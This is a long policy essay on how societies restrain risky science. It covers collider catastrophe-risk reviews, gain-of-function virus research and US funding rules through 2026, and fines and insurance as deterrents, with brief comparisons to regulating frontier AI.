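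Jaffe and colleagues found that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. To estimate the risk of vacuum decay, they used cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space and collide with matter. About 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened where their effects could have reached the Earth, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed space, the physicists put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 in 10^36.

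A strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make them, and they were negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely. They also noted that the Moon has not turned into strange matter, although it has no atmosphere to protect it and iron nuclei from space have hit iron in its surface about 10^28 times.

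### How small is small enough?

The reviewers used the Moon's survival to set a limit on the risk from RHIC, which required assumptions about how strangelets form and move. They put the chance of destroying the Earth in ten years below about 2 in 10 billion under their most favourable assumptions and below about 1 in 10,000 under their least favourable ones. The first version of the review described the second limit as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

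In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, three CERN theorists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), estimated the risk from how often stars explode. Any strangelets that cosmic rays made in space would end up in newly forming stars and blow them up, but astronomers see few such explosions. From this, the theorists put the risk to Earth below 1 in 50 million over ten years. They concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt" and could run safely for 500 million years.

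Kent pointed out that this last claim was wrong. A limit of 1 in 50 million per decade is 2 in a billion per year, which over 500 million years averages one disaster. The calculation therefore did not rule out a high chance that such a long run would destroy the Earth.

Kent's main criticism was that the limits on the probability of catastrophe were too weak for what was at stake. He multiplied each limit by the six billion people then alive to get the expected number of deaths, which was up to 120 for the CERN theorists' limit and 60,000 for the weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven review. No government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so Kent argued that these limits alone could not justify running one. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a handful of people. An equally strict limit on the risk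 of killing everyone would be about 1 in 10^15 per year, and far lower if future generations counted too.

These figures are limits rather than estimates, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. The Moon's survival provides only a weak limit because it could have survived by chance. If cosmic rays had created an average of one dangerous strangelet there over its whole history, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving.

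After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers tightened their limits tenfold and deleted the reassuring description. They said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and that their confidence was based on physical theory. That was a reasonable scientific answer, but it came late. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version of the review, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

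Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But risk analysts ordinarily do this to compare a small chance of many deaths with a larger chance of a few. Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed accepting any risk smaller than that of a giant asteroid strike, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying everybody dies of something.

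### Fast and slow black holes

The assurance about black holes did not last long. In 1999, Johnson notes, the Brookhaven reviewers called a collider powerful enough to pose even a remote danger from black holes "a pipe dream". In 2001 physicists suggested that if space had extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at tiny distances. In that case CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction, might make a black hole every second. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions.

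CERN published a new safety study in 2003. It relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that black holes give off radiation and evaporate, the smallest ones fastest. Most physicists believe this, but nobody has observed it happening. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for them not to evaporate. CERN still wanted an argument that would hold even if black holes were stable.

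Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) based the safety case in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* mainly on cosmic rays. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on with 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) of energy each. A cosmic ray that hits a proton at rest needs far more energy, about 10^17 electronvolts, to have the same effect, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least that much energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, without destroying either.

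The weakness in this argument is that black holes made in the LHC could be much slower than those made by cosmic rays. Protons that collide head-on largely cancel each other's momentum, so a black hole they produced could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. One made by a cosmic ray would travel at almost the speed of light and, if it had no electric charge, could pass straight through the Earth or the Sun and out into space. The survival of the Earth and the Sun would then be little evidence that slow black holes are safe.

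Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered this objection in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Steven Giddings had co-written one of the 2001 papers that raised the concern, and Michelangelo Mangano worked at CERN. They argued that a black hole created by a pair of particles should also be able to decay into particles, in about 10^-27 seconds. If black holes were stable, most would begin with an electric charge, and electrical forces would stop even fast ones inside the Earth or the Sun. Those bodies would have collected many by now without harm. Only stable black holes that had somehow lost their charge could still be a danger, and physicists have no consistent theory in which such objects exist.

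Giddings and Mangano then supposed that such black holes did exist. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance within which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would still be harmless when the Sun died. If it is greater, the black hole might destroy the Earth before then, and in a universe with six dimensions, including time, it might take only tens of thousands of years.

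For those cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. A heavy white dwarf would stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star. Strong magnetic fields can drain a cosmic ray's energy before it arrives, so they looked for heavy, old white dwarfs with weak fields. Johnson counts eight that met their conditions. The survival of these stars rules out dangerous black holes if the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is safe anyway below 20 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every distance.

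Neutron stars are denser than white dwarfs, but their magnetic fields are also stronger. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary companion star. Cosmic rays would make black holes in the companion, and neutral ones could pass into the neutron star unaffected by its field. These black holes would destroy the neutron star within about ten million years, yet some of these pairs are a billion years old. This check is less certain than the one from white dwarfs because it depends on how many cosmic rays are protons rather than heavier nuclei.

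The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that very small black holes might pass through white dwarfs too, and he suggested raising the LHC's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days to another of his arguments, which used a different model of black holes. According to Johnson, they never answered his argument about very small black holes. Two physicists who had developed that model later argued, with a colleague, that the LHC was safe.

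Physicists have since started such checks earlier. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did a similar analysis for a 100 TeV collider while it was still a proposal.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

Anyone who relies on a calculation of a tiny risk also has to allow for a mistake in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability:

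P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the only figure a safety report can provide. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

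P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Weapons physicists made a serious mistake of this kind in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to have the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million because they had left out reactions in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

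The RHIC argument also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in 10^12 per year.

The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate. Physicists have good reason to dispute the figure of one in a thousand, because an error in a proof that a machine is safe does not make the machine dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the total in the example would stay at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to use, but reply that anyone who wants to use a very low one should have to argue for it.

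A better response is to find a second, independent argument. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the total risk then falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, but still thought the LHC's safety report should not be the last word. Giddings and Mangano's arguments are not completely independent, because a deep enough mistake about gravity could affect several of them.

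CERN strengthened its assurances without new evidence. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, who relied on that work and included Mangano, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger, which would be true only if the argument could not be wrong. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the limit on the LHC's risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, and that nobody can put this chance anywhere near that low.

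### Who could have stopped the machines

The threat of damages could not deter anyone from risking an accident like this, because nobody would be left to claim them. So opponents had to persuade a court to stop the LHC before it started, and several tried.

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii, arguing that the US government, which had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, should first have studied its environmental impact. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small for the environmental law to apply. She wrote that the debate about the collider's risks was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the ruling would only have required a delay while officials wrote a report.

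A Swiss court dismissed another case because treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in the countries where it operates. In Germany, opponents tried to make their government use its CERN membership to stop the machine from running at full power. They failed, and by early 2009 they had appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email that gave no reasons.

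None of the rulings Johnson describes decided whether the LHC was safe. He argues that an American court with authority over CERN could have considered the question, and cites a 1946 case about a coal mine that threatened a railway with landslides. The appeal judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". A judge who took that literally would have to ban almost everything, so a court would still need a way to decide which fears were serious. Johnson suggests that judges who cannot follow the physics could instead examine the physicists' careers and deadlines, and what happens to colleagues who disagree.

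CERN's member governments had the power to stop the LHC. Each has one vote on the council that runs the laboratory, and most decisions need only a simple majority. The US Congress had already cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have reached nearly three times the LHC's energy. Construction began in Texas in the early 1990s, and Congress had spent $2 billion on the project when it cancelled it in October 1993. It did so because of the collider's cost and weak political support, not out of fear for the planet. Physicists at another laboratory saw the collider as competition, and scientists in other fields opposed it because they hoped to get the money, though they never did.

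The cancellation may have made honest discussion of risk harder. Many physicists lost their jobs, and students avoided the field. Johnson thinks particle physicists learned to stick together. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero wrote in 2000 that most colleagues he had consulted about RHIC seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity. He thanked several people for their help without naming them, so that nobody would associate them with his doubts.

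### What carries over to frontier AI

AI companies also do much of the risk assessment for their own products. The collider reviews show how this can go wrong even when the reviewers are experts who would die with everyone else if they were mistaken. The physicists had no selfish reason to accept a real danger, but they wanted their machines to run, and they described weak limits on the risk as comfortable. Kent could correct them because they had published their calculations. He recommends agreeing on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that it is real. AI companies could adopt these proposals, but outside experts would need to see much more of the companies' evidence than the public does.

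Whoever pays for a frontier model can stop it, as Congress stopped the Texas collider. But the collider depended on Congress, while an AI laboratory that loses one investor can look for another, as OpenAI's founders did when they fell out with Musk. Congress also acted for reasons unrelated to safety. A funder that can halt dangerous work may halt harmless work instead, or fund both.

Physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, more energetic than their own, as evidence that their experiments were safe. The biggest difference with AI is that nothing like a frontier model has ever occurred in nature. Evolution did produce human intelligence, but humans have harmed many other species, so that precedent offers little reassurance.

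The estimated risks also differ. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and the AI researchers Sun interviewed often said around 10%. These figures are judgements rather than calculations, but at that level, correcting for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed hardly matters. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk rising from 10% to 10.001%. Collider physicists were arguing about whether a strong case for safety might contain a hidden mistake, while developers of frontier AI do not yet have a case that strong.

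## Virus research: rules that follow public money

Congress stopped the Texas collider by refusing to pay for it. The US government has withheld funding more selectively from gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of these experiments are routine and safe, but the disputed ones may make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. Like collider physicists, the scientists who do them mostly depend on public grants and are unlikely to get rich from the results.

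### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams tried to find out whether it could. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam genetically altered the virus. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, with laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, combined it with H1N1, another flu virus. Both teams produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu experiments. Both worked under subcontracts from a single award, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The money came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research.

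Fouchier presented his result at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Other scientists feared that it might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon. Ferrets are an imperfect model for humans, so nobody knew whether either virus would spread among people, and there was no acceptable way to find out.

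### What the work was for

According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the two teams wanted to identify genetic changes that help the virus spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in samples from birds. Supporters also hoped the results would help vaccine makers prepare. A similar virus might already have been evolving in nature. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that every mutation in Fouchier's virus existed in some natural flu strain, though no single strain had them all.

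The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) rejected both benefits in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Officials were not watching closely enough to use such a warning. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu, involving over five million birds, but a major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became available. When another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China, most live bird markets stayed open even though scientists soon had much stronger evidence of danger than a list of mutations.

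The list might also mislead because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When researchers put some of the ferret mutations into more recent H5N1 strains, those strains did not attach well to human cells. Vaccine developers replied that they had made many vaccines without knowing in molecular detail how a virus spreads. Lipsitch and Galvani thought scientists could learn more, and more cheaply, by studying single viral proteins, viruses that cannot reproduce, or seasonal flu strains to which people already have some immunity. They accepted that a full understanding would eventually require work on whole viruses.

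They also estimated the risk of an accident. In American laboratories with the second-highest level of containment, about two infections occur for every 1,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

If an infected worker has a 10% chance of starting an extensive outbreak, the programme has nearly a 2% chance of causing one. Published estimates of the chance that an infected worker starts such an outbreak range from 5% to 60%, which would put the programme's risk between about 1% and 11%. If the resulting pandemic killed a hypothetical million people, a 2% risk would amount to almost 20,000 expected deaths, the measure Kent applied to colliders.

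Fouchier replied in 2015 that the average rate did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra precautions and vaccinated staff. He put its risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. He was right that an average can overstate the risk at a careful laboratory. But the chance of an error in his reasoning must be vastly larger than the risk he calculated, a weakness Ord and colleagues also found in collider safety reports. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that its staff had accidentally contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and precautions designed for H5N1 don't help much when people don't know they are handling it.

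That accident was one of several at government laboratories that year, and it escalated the dispute. A group of scientists including Lipsitch, the Cambridge Working Group, called for researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared them with those of safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such work "can be performed safely and is essential". The group argued that research results are often unexpected, which makes it hard to calculate risks and benefits accurately.

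That is true of basic research, but a funder still has to decide, and uncertainty about the benefits is an odd reason to accept a risk to everybody. Lipsitch's side has the stronger argument on experiments that create a new pandemic threat. Its argument is weaker for the many experiments that only study how an existing germ behaves, and the two kinds are not always easy to tell apart.

### Did the scientists want credit?

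Two teams reached similar results at almost the same time and sent them to the two most prestigious general science journals, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Fouchier also announced his before publication. This is consistent with a race for priority, and Hill and Stein found that biologists who expect to publish in a leading journal also expect more rivals. In April 2012 Fouchier said he would submit his paper without the export licence the Dutch government required, though he could have gone to prison for it. He applied for the licence under protest later that month and got it.

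None of this proves that he or Kawaoka was working for prestige. The original plan for limiting publication was to remove some details from the papers but still publish them in *Science* and *Nature* under the same names, so the teams could have kept most of the credit. Scientists also had a principle to defend. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld publicly funded results from publication at this stage because of possible misuse. Publications also help scientists win their next grant, so prestige and money are hard to separate even here. There is better evidence that the scientists cared a great deal about publishing, but we can only infer why.

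### From publication to funding

Each of the controls that followed addressed a weakness in the one before. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces most of them.

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish both papers without details that could help someone misuse the work. The board had no power to enforce this. In March 2012, after considering revised versions, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing one in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other. Fouchier had by then explained that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. Both papers appeared within months. The viruses already existed when the board first saw the papers, so it could have limited the spread of information but not the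 risk of an accident.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, or that used live strains already shown to spread between ferrets. They extended it, and it lasted a year. The pause disrupted the two teams' work less than it might have, because both had already done the experiments that caused the dispute. When the researchers ended it, they kept it in place for American laboratories, and for foreign ones with American funding, until the US government had settled its rules. Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands but had American funding, so it also had a reason to wait for those rules.

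By then the government was focusing on what to fund. A March 2012 policy required extra scrutiny of federally funded projects that used any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins and might have any of seven effects, such as making the germ or toxin easier to spread. According to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*, officials checked a few hundred projects and found that only a handful met the criteria.

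In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, added a stricter framework for H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's. A project had to meet seven conditions before the department would pay for it, including that it address an important public health question that no safer method could answer. Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the virus could evolve naturally. If a virus would probably never exist outside the laboratory, research to prepare for it has almost no benefit, and the laboratory is the only likely source of an outbreak.

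### The pause of 2014 and the reviews that replaced it

On 17 October 2014, after laboratory accidents that year, the White House paused funding for a broader set of experiments. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It applied to every federal agency, so that scientists could not take a project rejected by one agency to another. An agency's head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

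The pause initially stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS, under a rule meant for urgent cases. This could mean that the original pause was too broad or that the exemptions were too generous. The scientific community spent the next two years on the assessment that Lipsitch had asked for, which included two public symposia, a risk-benefit study by a private contractor and recommendations from the advisory board.

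In December 2017 the department ended the pause and adopted a new framework. A panel would review proposals to make any potential pandemic virus more dangerous before the department decided whether to fund them. The panel reviewed only a handful over the next five years, including two ferret projects from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, which the department approved in 2018 without announcing it. The government had delayed part of their work for about four years by controlling the money, but critics had no chance to challenge the decision to resume it.

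The next revision, in May 2024, combined this framework with the older rules for research that could be misused. It also dropped the condition that a virus could plausibly arise in nature, which Epstein considers a serious omission. Institutions had a year to prepare. The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### The suspensions of 2025

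The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order of 5 May, criticizes the previous administration for weak oversight. It cites COVID-19 as a warning, although scientists still dispute how the pandemic began. The order directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their current federal grants and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

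NIH acted quickly. On 18 June, its *Implementation Update* (2025) gave scientists until the end of the month to check their own projects and said NIH would accept no requests for exceptions. By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension, according to press reports collected by the Treatment Action Group (2025).

The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. Twelve fell under a part of the order about making germs resistant to treatment. Scientists often study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in order to find better drugs, and a broad reading of the order covers much of this work. The *Washington Post* reported that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the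 agency's own reviewers considered safe. The American Society for Microbiology and 39 other organisations complained in a letter (ASM, 2025) that NIH had halted tuberculosis methods used safely for more than 40 years.

These groups speak for people who lost funding or need the research, so some protest was certain. But the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules for over a decade, also had reservations, although he supported the order. Other experts thought the order's wording was vague enough to stop low-risk studies with large benefits. A ban on funding is easy to impose, and officials who would be blamed for a pandemic have little reason to keep it narrow.

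### The rules in late 2026

The replacement policy was due within 120 days of the order but took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) issued it on 20 July. It bans federal funding for work on biological agents if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven dangerous outcomes. These include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct germ. If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, a single independent panel must first review it to make sure it stays outside the ban.

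Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the proposals they say fall outside it. Researchers who discover that their work has become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception for up to three times what it lost. A false statement about a virus can therefore lead to large damages as well as the loss of a grant.

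NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until detailed rules existed. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the panel and until mid-November to publish the rules, while institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create review committees. Critics still disagree about how strict the system will be. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the microbiology society's warning that the ban will make responding to outbreaks harder. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

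In August NIH also proposed extending its laboratory safety guidelines, which now cover work with engineered genetic material, to toxins and to natural germs that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). Its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. Like the present guidelines, the new ones would be a condition of receiving NIH money.

### Horsepox and the private sponsor

In January 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada reported that it had made horsepox from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is probably extinct in the wild. The DNA cost about $100,000. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

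Critics feared that others could use similar methods to recreate smallpox. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century, and few people are now immune. Evans answered that the world had to accept that this was possible and work out how to deal with it. The American funding rules did not apply, because the team worked in Canada and no US agency had funded the work.

They would not have applied to a purely private laboratory in the United States either. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer listed germs and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. Horsepox was not on that list. The 2025 order gave officials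 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research and propose any new laws they needed. The policy of July 2026 says in a footnote that stopping all such research would still require a new statute, and leaves private funding to a working group.

### Whose money was it?

Rules that depend on the source of the money also cause disputes. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University described a coronavirus they had made by putting Omicron's spike protein onto the original strain from early 2020. In a type of mouse very susceptible to the virus, it killed 80% of those infected, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. The university therefore said the experiment had made the original virus less dangerous, while critics said it had made Omicron more dangerous.

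The NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases said the team should have told it about the plan, so that officials could decide whether it needed a review under the 2017 framework. The paper listed NIH grants among its sources of support. The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIH, because it had paid for the experiment itself and the grants had only helped develop tools and techniques used in the laboratory. Almost any well-equipped laboratory could make that argument, because public grants pay for equipment and train staff who then work on other projects. The university's safety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. The city requires approval regardless of who pays, so a laboratory can't avoid its review by funding an experiment itself.

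Since then the government has made institutions more accountable for research it doesn't fund. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that under the 2024 policy, an institution that took any federal money for life science was supposed to oversee its privately funded work in a similar way. The 2026 policy requires such institutions to look for dangerous research funded by others and report it every year, but only encourages them to stop it. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt these procedures and warned that refusing may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

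An institution that depends on public grants has a lot to lose by ignoring even mild encouragement. If a university receives $500 million a year in federal life-science funding, a five-year ban on that funding would cost it $2.5 billion, and even a 1% chance of the ban is an expected loss of $25 million. No sensible university would take that risk for a $100,000 experiment, however much one of its professors wanted to know the answer. A private laboratory with no federal grants would lose no funding under such a ban.

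### Paying for curiosity

Unlike a fine, withholding a grant works even if the scientist does not care about money. Without a laboratory, the scientist cannot run the experiment that would bring prestige or satisfy curiosity. Even if Fouchier and Kawaoka had been indifferent to wealth, they would still have needed someone to pay for ferrets, staff and secure rooms.

Rules attached to public money work only if the state pays for the research or if it is too expensive for anyone else. Many of the private sponsors these rules miss are companies such as Tonix, which want a profit and should respond to fines and liability. Rich patrons are harder to influence this way. Zimmer and Mueller mention that cryptocurrency fortunes have funded research on preventing pandemics, and a donor who wants to stop the next pandemic may care as little about a fine as the scientist does.

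Companies and their investors pay for most frontier AI, so American grant rules would have little effect on it. Even in biology, the 2026 policy does not ban purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country on the government's list of concern. The ban applies when someone asks for federal money to make the agent in a laboratory.

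Governments pay for some AI, and they could attach safety conditions to grants, time on public supercomputers and contracts for AI services. A company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere could refuse such a contract, though a very large military customer would be harder to turn down. OpenAI and DeepSeek could ignore conditions on grants and supercomputer time. Those conditions would bind the universities that made Apertus and the volunteers who made BLOOM, but neither model was close to the frontier.

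## Fines, prison, chips and licences

Conditions on public grants would bind almost no frontier laboratories, so a government that wants to restrain them needs other tools. Fines and prison deter only those who mind the penalty. Export controls, screening and licences make the forbidden act harder to carry out, so they can stop even someone who is indifferent to every penalty, as long as the government controls something that person needs.

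### The same offence by three developers

Under the rule for going ahead, an actor takes a forbidden step when aM + P + K > q(aF + L). Here M is the money gained, P is prestige, K is the satisfaction of curiosity, F is the fine, L is any loss of liberty or standing, q is the chance of punishment, and a is the weight the actor puts on money.

To illustrate how much a fine can do, suppose one unit of satisfaction is worth $10,000. A developer wants to release a dangerous model that will earn nothing, so M is 0, but will bring admiration and satisfied curiosity worth 100 units in total. The only penalty is a fine, so L is 0, and the developer has a 10% chance of having to pay it.

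A $1 million fine is worth 100 units, but a one-in-ten chance of it counts for only 10. The developer gains 100 units by releasing the model, so it does. At those odds, only a fine above $10 million would prevent the release. California's 2025 frontier AI law capped penalties at $1 million per violation, which in this example would only equal the gains even if punishment were certain.

A hobbyist developer who owns $50,000 can lose at most 5 units, so the threat weighs 0.5 whether the court sets the fine at $1 million or $1 billion. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described, since the hobbyist cares about money but has too little to lose.

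For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, by contrast, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or 30,000 units, and a 10% chance of paying it is an expected loss of 3,000 units. The company holds back even if its founder doesn't want to be rich, because the fine would take money it could have spent on chips and researchers. It would go ahead only if investors replaced about 97% of the fine.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The €15 million alternative matters for laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, though not for the hobbyist, who could not pay even 1% of it.

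The example makes fines on companies look more effective than they are, because it assumes that the release earns nothing. If M is not zero, the 3% fine stops the company only when the release would earn less than $29 million, and a successful frontier model earns far more. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that investors expect steadily better models in return. A fine of this size might lead such a company to drop a reckless side project, but it probably wouldn't delay the main product. If the company were certain to pay the fine, the $29 million limit would rise to $299 million. But while regulators can easily see that a company has released a model, they are much less likely to notice that it skipped a safety test.

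*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two ways of dealing with people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. The state can require them to own a minimum amount before they start, or to buy insurance. Suppose a hobbyist has $50,000, and a careless release has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm while a careful one has a 1% chance. Without insurance, the hobbyist can lose at most $50,000, so being careful reduces their expected loss by only $4,500. An insurer who could see the precautions would charge about $100,000 for the careless release and $10,000 for the careful one, so being careful would save $90,000 in premiums.

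If an insurer can't see whether a developer takes precautions, it charges the same premium whether or not the developer takes them, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to do so. This is a serious problem for AI because outsiders often can't tell how well a developer has tested a model. Both requirements also keep out people with few assets who would have done no harm. A hobbyist who plans to upload a model anonymously is also unlikely to buy insurance beforehand.

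### When a fine makes things worse

The rule assumes that adding a fine changes nothing else. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels.

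Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week. They averaged about 16 during the 12 weeks of fines and about 19 in the four weeks after they dropped the fine. At the four centres that never charged a fine, late arrivals fell from 10 a week to about 8.

One explanation is that the fine turned a duty to the teacher into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on information. The contract said nothing about lateness, so parents might have feared that the centre would expel their child if they were late too often. Once they saw the notice of the fine, they knew that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew it after the centre dropped the fine.

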